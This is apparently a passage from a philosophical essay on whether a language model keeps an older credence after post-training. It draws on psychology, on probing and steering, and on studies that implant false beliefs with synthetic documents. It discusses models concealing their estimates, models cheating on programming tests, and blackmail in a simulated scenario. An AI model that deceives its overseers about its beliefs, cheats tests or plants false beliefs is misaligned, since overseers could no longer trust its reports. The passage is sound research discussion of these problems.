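The frightened worker may say in public that an arrested engineer was certainly a spy, but privately give this a credence of 0.1. Older dispositional accounts had trouble with such people because they tied belief to outward behaviour, and he outwardly behaves like a believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these accounts had to either misdescribe him or add conditions to the account, such as that he would speak up if the political climate changed. Liberal dispositionalists have an easier answer because they also count private episodes. The worker silently tells himself that the charge is absurd, and he feels disgust when the crowd applauds. These private tendencies make him a doubter at least as much as what he would say in a safer year does.

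The worker's credence also survives on both versions of the representational criterion. It meets the presence version because he has a stored estimate of the engineer's guilt. It meets the role version because the estimate still falls when he hears a rumour that the confession was forced, and still leads him to take food to the engineer's wife after dark. Fear only keeps the estimate from affecting what he says in public.

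Fear cannot excuse everything he does, though. Schwitzgebel (2008) suggests in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that, roughly, we should reject an excuse if accepting it would undermine the usefulness of the generalisation it is meant to protect. Ascribing doubt to the worker is useful because it predicts the food parcels and what he whispers to his brother. If he also informed on colleagues when nobody would have noticed his silence, and avoided the engineer's wife even in the dark, ascribing doubt to him would predict almost nothing, and it would be hard to argue that he doubted at all.

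The economist Timur Kuran studied whole societies of such people in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran calls what they do preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran's account, each person has a threshold, which is how much open opposition there must be before they join it. Imagine ten workers who will protest once 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others are protesting. The first protests alone and nobody follows. If one of the workers who needed two others needs only one, that worker joins the first, the two of them are enough to bring in a third, and so on until all ten are protesting. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

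A threshold is a conditional disposition with a number attached, so a dispositionalist can count it as part of what a person thinks. Thresholds can also make ordinary observation badly misleading. An observer could have watched the factory for years before the one threshold changed and seen nine workers who seemed contented. Someone who tests a post-trained model only with the kinds of questions users ask is in a similar position.

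### Opinions with no way out

In a 1963 paper, Hilary Putnam imagined people who conceal far more than the Muscovite does. His "super-Spartans" feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. In a more extreme version, they do not even admit to knowing what pain is. Putnam was arguing against the behaviourist view that talk of pain is really talk of pain behaviour, but his example can be adapted to belief. A super-Muscovite would never let a doubt about the purges show, even among friends.

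A behaviourist can reply that super-Spartans would still cry out if they stopped caring about self-control. But caring is a mental state, so Chisholm's objection applies again. A liberal dispositionalist can accept that objection, but a strict behaviourist cannot.

The Weather Watchers in Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) would not act even if their motives changed, because they are rooted to the ground and have no body parts with which to do anything about the weather. A liberal dispositionalist can still attribute credences to them on the basis of their surprise and their inferences, and a representationalist can do so on the basis of a state that is updated by evidence about clouds and used in those inferences. Only a strict behaviourist has to deny that they have credences.

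The Weather Watcher is a harder case for the dispositional criterion when applied to a language model. Schwitzgebel's belief* leaves out conscious experience, so surprise no longer counts and only inference remains. If those inferences never reach the model's text, a dispositionalist could still say that the model tends to pass from one internal state to another, but would need evidence about internal states to show it, the same evidence a representationalist uses. The two criteria are therefore easiest to tell apart when a credence still has some influence on behaviour.

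### When saying changes believing

So far the private opinion has stayed fixed while the public one changed, but in people, making a public statement can also change the private opinion. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had Stanford students spend half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer, who appeared to be conducting a separate survey and did not know what each student had been paid, asked all the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

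Students who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who received $20 gave −0.05, which was not reliably different, and those who received $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance. Knowing that one dislikes the tasks clashes with knowing that one has praised them. If D stands for everything that clashes with the statement and C for everything that supports having made it, the discomfort depends on:

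D / (D + C)

If D is 4, a small payment that makes C equal to 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, and a large payment that makes C equal to 16 gives 0.2. The well-paid student has a good reason for lying and can keep the old opinion. The badly paid student has little excuse, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting. By this reasoning, the frightened Muscovite's opinion is fairly safe, because the threat of arrest is an excellent reason to praise the purges. A colleague who praises them to get a slightly better flat is more likely to come to believe the praise.

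The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after exclusions. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped more students from the $1 group (7 of 27) than from the $20 group (4 of 24). Two of those dropped from the $1 group had told the next participant that the experiment was really boring, and excluding people who stick to their opinion makes a group look more persuadable than it is.

Later researchers usually asked people to write an essay instead of telling a lie, and varied their freedom to refuse instead of their payment. If dissonance theory is right, students who write against their own view should change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 recruits. The study was modelled on a 1983 experiment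 that had found a very large effect with only ten people per group. Most of the students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Some of them were told they could decline and others were just told to write, while a comparison group wrote about other university policies.

The students free to decline averaged 2.60 and the instructed students 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means strong support for the increase. Being free to decline made no detectable difference. The comparison group averaged 2.14, a gap of 0.26 standard deviations, so arguing for the increase had made students somewhat more favourable to it.

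Critics pointed out that the instructed students also felt fairly free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that such students had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose results researchers had taken to support cognitive dissonance theory. They accept that one failed replication does not refute the theory. People who produce arguments for a position do move towards it a little, whether or not anyone gave them a choice. That finding held up, and it matters more for whether a belief persists.

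Discomfort may not be why the students' opinions shifted. Students who argued for higher fees did report more discomfort than the comparison group. But among those free to decline, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the increase afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort drove the change. Vaidis and colleagues also consider the simpler possibility that students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons. The shift was about half a point, and after five minutes of advocacy the essay writers still firmly opposed higher fees. Nineteen years of advocacy, from 1937 until Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, might leave much less of the old opinion in place.

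*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on a language model. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its stated evaluation moved toward the essay's position, and moved further when the prompt presented the task as a free choice. Cummins and colleagues object, in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers, and that this does not require anything like a self. Lehr and colleagues reply that they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance.

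The dispute matters less for post-training than it might seem, because the experiment did not change the model's weights. The essay was only part of the text the model was continuing when it gave its evaluation. A new conversation without the essay would start from the same weights as before, which is not true after post-training.

### Childhood theories under scientific ones

Students in a physics class may still believe that heavy objects fall faster, even though they aren't hiding that belief. The best-known test of this is Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel's *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012). According to Scientific American, they measured how quickly and accurately 150 college students responded to 200 statements about nature. Their earlier paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), described a version with 65 students and gave separate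 figures for ten subjects ranging from fractions to evolution.

Half of the statements had the same answer in the childhood theory and the scientific one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth," which is true in both. The other half had opposite answers, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth," which is true only in the childhood theory. True and false statements were equally common in each half, and the two halves were about equal in length and complexity of wording. If scientific theories replaced childhood ones, no childhood theory would be left to interfere when the two disagree, and students should do equally well on both halves.

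On average across the ten subjects, the students judged 84% of the agreed statements correctly but only 63% of the disputed ones. They were also slower on the disputed statements in every subject, by amounts ranging from 0.1 seconds for inheritance to 0.6 seconds for fractions. The average delay was about a third of a second, on judgements that took three to four seconds.

The errors are weaker evidence than the delays. On disputed statements about evolution and mechanics, the students were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and some of them had probably never absorbed the scientific theory. A student who still believes the childhood theory has not learned over it. The delays remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel looked only at correct answers, which suggests that students were slower even when they knew the answer. Within those correct answers, the delays were statistically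 reliable in nine of the ten subject areas.

Shtulman and Valcarcel also report a longer delay in subjects that people master late, such as evolution, than in those they master early, such as fractions, which would suggest that old theories fade with practice. This part of the result is doubtful, because their figures for the separate subjects average about 0.30 seconds for the late ones and 0.38 seconds for the early ones.

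Later experiments have found the same basic pattern in chemistry, geometry and algebra, and among high-school students as well as adults. In one, people took longer to judge that a wooden ball floats better than a lead one when the wooden ball was larger than when the balls were the same size. Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. In a 2009 study by Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill, even biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals.

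In a 2007 study, Tania Lombrozo, Deborah Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik found that people with Alzheimer's disease tended to accept explanations that young children also like, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. Healthy people of the same age rejected them. The patients presumably learned nothing about rain from the disease, so it seems to have removed something that had been suppressing an old way of thinking.

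Some of these results could instead reflect beliefs that people form afresh each time, which reaction times cannot distinguish from beliefs held for twenty years. The sun appears to cross the sky every day, so an adult may keep rebuilding the childhood theory from experience. Likewise, a purpose may be the first explanation for rain that occurs to anyone who has lost access to their other knowledge.

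### Fear that returns

Researchers can control what an animal experiences between the first lesson and the test. The psychologist Mark Bouton studied extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before an electric shock becomes afraid of the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear disappears, and an observer might conclude that the rat has forgotten the connection.

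In 1979 Bouton and Robert Bolles paired a tone with shocks in one chamber, then gave the rats extinction training in another. When the rats returned to the first chamber, they feared the tone again, although nobody had paired it with another shock. This is called renewal. Fear can also return after a period of rest, as Ivan Pavlov had already observed with other learned responses, or after a shock without the tone. Because the animal relearns nothing about the tone itself in these cases, they are better evidence than fast relearning that the original learning survived.

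A well-known learning rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, helps to explain how a system can lose a response without losing what produced it. Each signal has a strength, and the animal's expectation of a shock is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. After each trial, every signal that was present changes by:

change = rate × (actual shock − expected shock)

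If the tone were the only signal, extinction would take its strength from 1 to 0 and erase the old learning. But the chamber is a signal too. Suppose the tone starts at 1 and the new chamber at 0, and both change at the same rate. Each drops by 0.5, leaving the tone at 0.5 and the chamber at −0.5. Their sum, the expected shock, is now zero, so no error remains and learning stops. If the rat then hears the tone in a neutral chamber, it expects half a shock.

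Bouton doubted that this explanation was complete, because the extinction chamber showed no sign of negative strength in other tests. In Bouton's account, the tone acquires a second meaning, much as a word can have two, and the surroundings help the animal retrieve one or the other. Bouton also found that the first meaning carried over to new places fairly easily, while the second was tied more closely to the place where the animal learned it.

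The arithmetic carries over to the bridge if we use log-odds. Post-training has to raise the model's answer from 0.85 (a probability of 0.7) to 2.12 (0.89), an increase of 1.27. If the whole increase becomes attached to the question-and-answer format, the model will return to a probability of 0.7 when it continues the unfinished guidebook page. If half becomes attached to the format and half to the statement about the arches, the log-odds on the guidebook page will be 0.85 + 0.635, or about 1.48, a probability of 0.81. If all of it becomes attached to the statement, the probability on the page will also be 0.89. Training that rewards only the answers to users does not by itself favour any of these outcomes, since the answers are the same in all three. Bouton's asymmetry, if it applied to networks, would favour the outcomes in which the older estimate returns outside the format of the later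 training.

### Whether the remainder is a belief

The evidence so far does not settle whether what survives in these students and rats is still a belief. The student says that the Earth goes round the sun, would bet on it at very long odds and uses it to explain the seasons. A delay of a third of a second is a small departure from that pattern, so by the dispositional criterion the student holds the scientific belief and has lost the childhood one. The rat's dispositions are more evenly divided, since it fears the tone in one chamber but not in the other.

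Representationalists can say more about the student. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think that people keep beliefs in separate stores, so someone can hold two contradictory beliefs for years without bringing them together. They borrow an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this view, the student has stored two theories of the sky, and the delay is a sign that both became active. The childhood theory survives on the presence version, but only in part on the role version, because it interferes with judgements and rarely decides one.

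Tamar Gendler would call the remainder an "alief" rather than a belief. An alief is an innate or habitual tendency to respond to something in a certain way, and it does not change with the evidence as a belief should. Schwitzgebel replies that habits do adjust to evidence, if slowly. Someone who starts parking in a new car park soon sets off in the right direction when leaving the office. By that standard, the childhood theory of the sky looks more like an alief than most habits do, since years of contrary evidence have not removed it. The post-trained model's old estimate could be an alief or a credence. If a chronicle in the prompt moved the probability on the guidebook page up or down by the right amount, the estimate would be a credence by the role version's standard, even if it rarely appeared.

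Darrell Rowbottom instead describes divided people as switching back and forth between two beliefs. Schwitzgebel asks what such a person believes while mowing the lawn and thinking of neither. The question is just as awkward for a model whose probability depends on the format of the prompt, because between conversations there is no prompt to determine the probability. Kittle's treatment of the metal rods avoids this difficulty, because on it the model can have both dispositions all the time.

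### Which of them post-training resembles

Post-training can teach a model to say 0.89, the answer raters prefer, without leaving it with a hidden belief that the answer is 0.7. A Muscovite who hid his opinions in 1937 had what concealment requires: a motive (avoiding arrest), a private life in which he rehearsed his real opinion, and a continuous identity, so that in 1956 he could remember what he had thought in 1937. Post-training does not have to create any of these, because a network can give the answers that raters reward without representing the difference between what is true and what is safe to say.

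Some training might nevertheless produce a model that keeps one estimate for its own use and gives another to its audience. Researchers could look for this in a particular model, but they could not infer it merely from the fact that post-training changed the model's answers. A model's statement that it is hiding its opinion would not establish concealment either, since models readily play the part of someone with a secret.

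Overlaid learning requires much less of a system than concealment does. The system learns one thing, then learns another that conflicts with it, and the later lesson governs its responses in the contexts where it was taught. Students and rats meet this description without any motive to deceive, and so does a post-trained model. If the model is concealing a credence of 0.7, the figure should appear when honesty becomes safe or profitable, for example in a bet. If later learning covers the old credence, its appearance should depend little on the stakes and a lot on the format. The 0.7 would appear in unfinished guidebooks, scraps of dialogue and other texts unlike those used in post-training, even if nothing depended on the answer.

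However, students and rats usually learn something about the world from the later lesson. A tone without a shock is evidence that the tone has become harmless, and astronomy lessons give reasons to think that the Earth moves. Raters' preference for firm answers is not evidence about the bridge. In that respect, post-training is closer to teaching a hesitant salesman to say "definitely". He speaks differently, and his opinion of the product may later shift a little in the same direction, as happened with the students who argued for higher fees.

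The comparison is also weak because full post-training changes the weights that produced the old answer. Learning changes connections in the brain too, but the brain seems to protect much of its older learning, and artificial networks often do not. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network trained on one task and then another can almost completely lose its ability to do the first, which they call catastrophic forgetting. An anchor works against such losses, but only on the prompts used in reward training. So the survival of childhood theories in students makes it plausible that a credence survives in a network, but doesn't show that it does.

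A model also has no experience between training sessions. The student sees the sun rise every morning, and the rat's fear can return after a few quiet weeks, but a model with fixed weights does not change while nobody is using it. This makes the evidence from models easier to interpret in one way. If the 0.7 reappears on the guidebook page, the model cannot have relearned it by observing medieval bridges in the meantime, so the information must have come from the weights or from the page itself.

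Psychologists can't question a student's eight-year-old self, so they have to infer the childhood theory from small delays in the student's answers. Developers who keep a copy of the base model can give it and the post-trained model the same prompt, such as a guidebook page, and compare the probabilities they assign. The copy shows what the old credence was, but not whether the post-trained model still has it.

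## Tests for belief-like states inside a language model

To test whether the old credence of 0.7 survives under the role version of the representational criterion, researchers have to read the post-trained network's activations, alter them, and see what else changes.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models call for this approach for two reasons. First, researchers can't really pay a model for winning a bet, and it is unclear that the model would care about the money. Second, they can see and alter every number in the network, and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like. The second reason still holds, but the first has weakened since 2024, because capable models now make orderly choices in tasks like those Smolin and Wilder set.

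### Reading a state with a probe

To build a linear probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run each statement through the model and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where the network has been able to take in the whole statement. Each statement becomes a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The researchers then choose a weight for each number (together, w) and a constant b so that

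P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. Finally, they try the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the probe as measuring how far along it each statement lies.

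The last step matters because, with thousands of activations and only a few hundred statements, some choice of w will separate almost any two groups, even groups picked by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore also fit probes to scrambled targets and check how much better the real probe does. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used such controls and also controlled for the prediction of the next token. In one of its 40 artificial text sources, the belief and the prediction are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot distinguish them. The bridge example raises the same worry. When the guidebook page breaks off just before the number, a state with a strength of 0.7 might be an estimate of the arches or only preparation for printing "seven".

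The probe's output is also easy to misread as a credence. A probe fitted to true and false labels estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the activations. If a layer only weakly encodes something the model is certain about, the probe may output 0.7. So an output of 0.7 for the arches before and after post-training would not by itself show that a credence of 0.7 survived.

If a linear probe finds no trace of the old estimate in the post-trained model, the estimate might be gone, or it might be spread over several tokens. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes predicting a reasoning model's final answer from single tokens did little better than chance at any layer, but probes that weighted and combined the activations of many tokens succeeded.

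Even an excellent probe shows only that information can be read from the model's internal states. The model may not use that information, just as an engineer may keep a list of old estimates without using it.

### Changing the state

Steering tests whether the network uses what a probe reads. While the model is processing a text, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activations at one layer and let the later layers run as usual:

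new h = h + a × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This raises w·h by exactly a. If the probe reads log-odds of 0.85 for the seven arches, a push of 1.27 brings the reading to 2.12, which is the step from 0.7 to 0.89. That change in the reading is guaranteed by the arithmetic and proves nothing. The evidence is in what the model does next. If it now pays more for the ticket and also raises its estimate for the six piers, the later layers must be using something along that direction.

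Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested a candidate truth direction by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" with and without altering the model's internal state along that direction. A direction that affected only the choice between those two words could pass such a test, so it helps to look at other behaviour as well. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state guides its advice.

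Steering could in principle separate two models that give the same answers about the bridge. If researchers pushed each model's internal log-odds down by 0.85, the model that exaggerates an internal 0.7 would fall to log-odds of 0 and report 0.5. The model that faithfully reports an internal 0.89 would fall to 1.27 and report 0.78. To make this comparison, researchers would have to work out how large the push is on each network's own scale from the way that network combines its estimates. They would also need to try random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a network's output.

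### Four conditions and how a state can fail them

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Credences should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which people expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. In Herrmann and Levinstein's form of the Brier score, a reported credence of x scores 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and only about 0.75 from reporting 0.89. A state that tracked how familiar the names in a statement are would fail this condition, because it would be about as strong for "Paris is in Spain" as for "Paris is in France". Researchers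 have to check accuracy on settled facts like these rather than on the bridge, because they may not know the answer there themselves.

Coherence requires that rewording a statement not change its reading, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, and that the same method work for statements joined by "and" or "or". A state with a strength of 0.7 for both the claim that the bridge had seven arches and its negation would fail. A probe built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell failed in a similar way. It was highly accurate on their own data, which contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after it had trained on some other negated sentences. The probe had evidently picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original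 data. The models may be part of the problem, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction and that more capable models handle negation more consistently.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that separated true from false statements about number sizes, but not about city locations, would fail. The evidence on real models is mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) lists studies in which truth directions carried over to new subjects and even to strategic deception, and others whose authors concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it mostly serves the investigator. A network with one kind of state for bridges and another for medicine could still have credences about both, so a lack of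 uniformity is only weak evidence that a credence has disappeared.

The use criterion requires the network to rely on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it works out what to write. The engineer's list fails this criterion but could meet the other three, since its entries might be accurate, coherent and stored in one format. This makes use the most important of the four criteria for the role version. It is also the hardest to test, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but use them differently. Researchers therefore need some idea of a model's goals before they can say what steering ought to change.

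Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods for matching internal features to beliefs are too fragile, and want to ground interpretation in behaviour. The use condition partly answers this objection, because steering experiments measure behaviour. The objection applies more strongly to work that relies on probes alone.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on large language models. They fitted linear probes, with controls, to the residual stream, which is the running list of activations that each layer adds to, and to individual attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The results were good for accuracy, since large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and for use, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed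 what the models did. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by transferring probes between datasets, was only moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially good for single attention heads.

This is good evidence that large models have some internal states that track truth and affect behaviour. It is less helpful for identifying a credence of 0.7, because a state can distinguish plain truths from plain falsehoods and still be a poor guide to the difference between 0.7 and 0.89. That difference depends heavily on coherence, the condition with the weakest result. Uniformity also depends on the probe's training data, so a probe fitted only to capitals and rivers might miss an estimate about arches that the model does have.

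### A condition that spans post-training

All four conditions apply to a model at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein say explicitly that their coherence condition places no constraint on how a model's beliefs at one time relate to its beliefs at another. In people, the standard Bayesian constraint is conditionalisation. If P₀ is a person's credence function before learning E and nothing else, the new credence in any proposition should be

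P₁(p) = P₀(p given E)

By this rule the credence in the seven arches should have stayed at 0.7, but a credence can also change without evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to deny that a model has beliefs because they shift while its weights are changing, and leave stability over time to further work. That seems right for deciding whether a model has beliefs at all. Deciding whether it has kept one needs a further condition, which would have to require at least the following:

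- the states before and after training are about the same proposition, so they respond alike to rewordings, negations and related claims such as the one about the piers;
- they have the same strength, on a scale fixed by how each version of the network uses its own state;
- the later state still passes the test of use, including a suitable response when a prompt supplies new evidence;
- the later state comes from the earlier one, and post-training did not build it from nothing.

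A test of whether a credence survives post-training should allow its representation to move. Training may rotate the direction in activation space that encodes the credence, in which case a probe fitted to the base model would fail on the post-trained model even though the credence was intact. A newly fitted probe could find the rotated direction, but it might also find information that the network has stopped using. Telling these cases apart would take at least three checks: applying the old probe to the post-trained model, fitting a new one, and steering along the directions they find.

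The last requirement on the list is the hardest to test. Researchers could copy the base model's activations for the bridge into the post-trained model at the same layer. If the later layers processed the copy much as they process the model's own state, that would suggest they still use the base model's format. Researchers could run the same test on the model that other developers trained from scratch. If the copy worked in the post-trained model but not in the one trained from scratch, that would be fairly good evidence of descent, though not proof.

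### Facts implanted by training

The case for masking would be stronger if later training could only hide a model's beliefs and never change them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change the beliefs of Llama 3.3 70B, which had already gone through post-training, by implanting 24 false facts, usually one at a time. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that treated the false fact as true, and the researchers trained Llama to predict 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the fact in a persuasive prompt or edited selected weights directly.

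"Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?" uses three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model believes each implanted fact. First, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, to see whether it used the fact in related reasoning. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief withstood challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model represented the implanted fact internally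 as it represents facts it knows to be true.

Editing the weights directly did not produce coherent beliefs. Prompting and training on documents both produced models that used the false fact in related tasks, with egregious falsehoods as the main exception. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some defended it with supporting details from the documents. More time to think made little difference in a separate test on six facts with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

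The ordinary truth probe did not detect this contrast. Slocum and colleagues fitted it to 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. For most kinds of fact, it classified the implanted version as true and the original as false, whether the fact was implanted through prompts or documents. So a probe can classify a claim as true even if the model gives it up after a few questions.

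A stricter test set out to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and fitted each probe to 59 of the 60 topics before trying it on the last. The true implants were there so that the probe could not succeed just by spotting which facts came from synthetic documents. The result depended on how plausible the false fact was:

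| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
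| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

A probe's ability to detect that a fact was implanted does not show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed, and that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. A person can likewise remember that a fact came from a peculiar book and still believe it. The gravity case does look like an overlay, though, because the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A dispositionalist would call this in-between belief.

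The events before the end of the training data are the most useful comparison for the bridge, because the model had seen evidence for the original fact. In three of those five cases, a linear probe could not distinguish the new fact from a true one. Later training can therefore sometimes create a state that passes the available tests for belief. An investigator who finds a post-trained model saying 0.89 should take the possibility that it now believes 0.89 as seriously as the possibility that the answer masks a different credence. A belief about a minor detail of a medieval bridge, based on patchy evidence, should be easy to replace. On the other hand, the developers in the bridge example rewarded firm answers and supplied no documents, so the experiment does not show that their training changed the model's belief.

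### Where implanted beliefs last and where they give way

Slocum and colleagues worked on a model that had already been post-trained. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, implanted beliefs before post-training and tested for them afterwards. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on documents that mentioned invented entities, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. The finished model assigned a probability of about 0.95 to those entities being real, compared with 0.53 for a model that had the same post-training without the documents. They measured this by having the model choose between "real" and "fictional", and averaged the results over several wordings. The credence clearly survived post-training on the dispositional criterion too, although this post-training was light by industry standards and included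 no reward training.

They also found a shortcut that bears on how the two kinds of training interact. If Δ is the change in weights that the documents produce in the base model, adding Δ to the weights of an existing post-trained model gives

post-trained + Δ = base + Δ + (post-trained − base)

This method treats learning the documents and post-training as separate changes that add up. It worked well for five false facts, with a belief score of 82 out of 100, compared with 93 when the researchers trained the post-trained model on the documents directly. Nutter and colleagues conclude that the new knowledge is largely independent of what post-training changes. This supports the view that beliefs survive post-training on subjects it leaves alone. It is weaker evidence that confidence survives, since a preference for firm answers could affect every subject.

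Direct training on the post-trained model also changed beliefs that the documents never mentioned. In one set of models, the average probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%. When Nutter and colleagues used probes as well as questions, both measures showed that the models distinguished less sharply between real and invented things, but the measures differed on which beliefs had changed. Invented things seemed more real in the models' answers to questions, while most of the change in the probes was in real things, whose average fell from 76% to 60%.

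Post-training can weaken what a model learned earlier. Nutter and colleagues also examined a 120-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on documents about good values. Before post-training, it never used blackmail in a simulated scenario, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After post-training, the rates were 32.5% and 45%, so most of the relative benefit was gone. These rates measure tendencies to act, not credences, but they are a reason not to assume that what a base model has learned will last.

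*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tests the depth of a model's belief by training the model further. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by ending the program before the tests run, often start to behave badly in unrelated situations. The effect largely disappears if the prompt during training says that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief could have the same effect as the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to expose flaws, and the model then defended that view in direct questions, in related tasks and in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

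They suggest that the documents failed to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. Documents that created a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, did steer later training as intended. The implanted view therefore lacked an effect that the same content had in a prompt. It is debatable whether this means the view was not a belief, since someone can sincerely think that bluffing at poker is harmless and still become a more habitual liar by doing it. The result does show that tests of a finished model may miss differences that matter once training resumes.

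Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then tested it on new facts and measured how often it acted on a fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When they translated middle-layer activations recorded during the answers into words, terms like "false" and "wrong" came up in the original model but hardly at all in the trained one. Yet the trained model abandoned the facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

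A further round of reward training penalised the model for mentioning the tag, and its scores for belief rose. Sutradhar and Roger point out that the scores were then harder to trust, because the training had targeted nearly the same thing that the tests measured. The model might have come to treat the facts as its own, or only learned not to mention their source.

### What training on answers cannot guarantee

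Developers would have less need to search a model's activations if they could train it to report its beliefs honestly. Getting a model to do this even on matters developers cannot check is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

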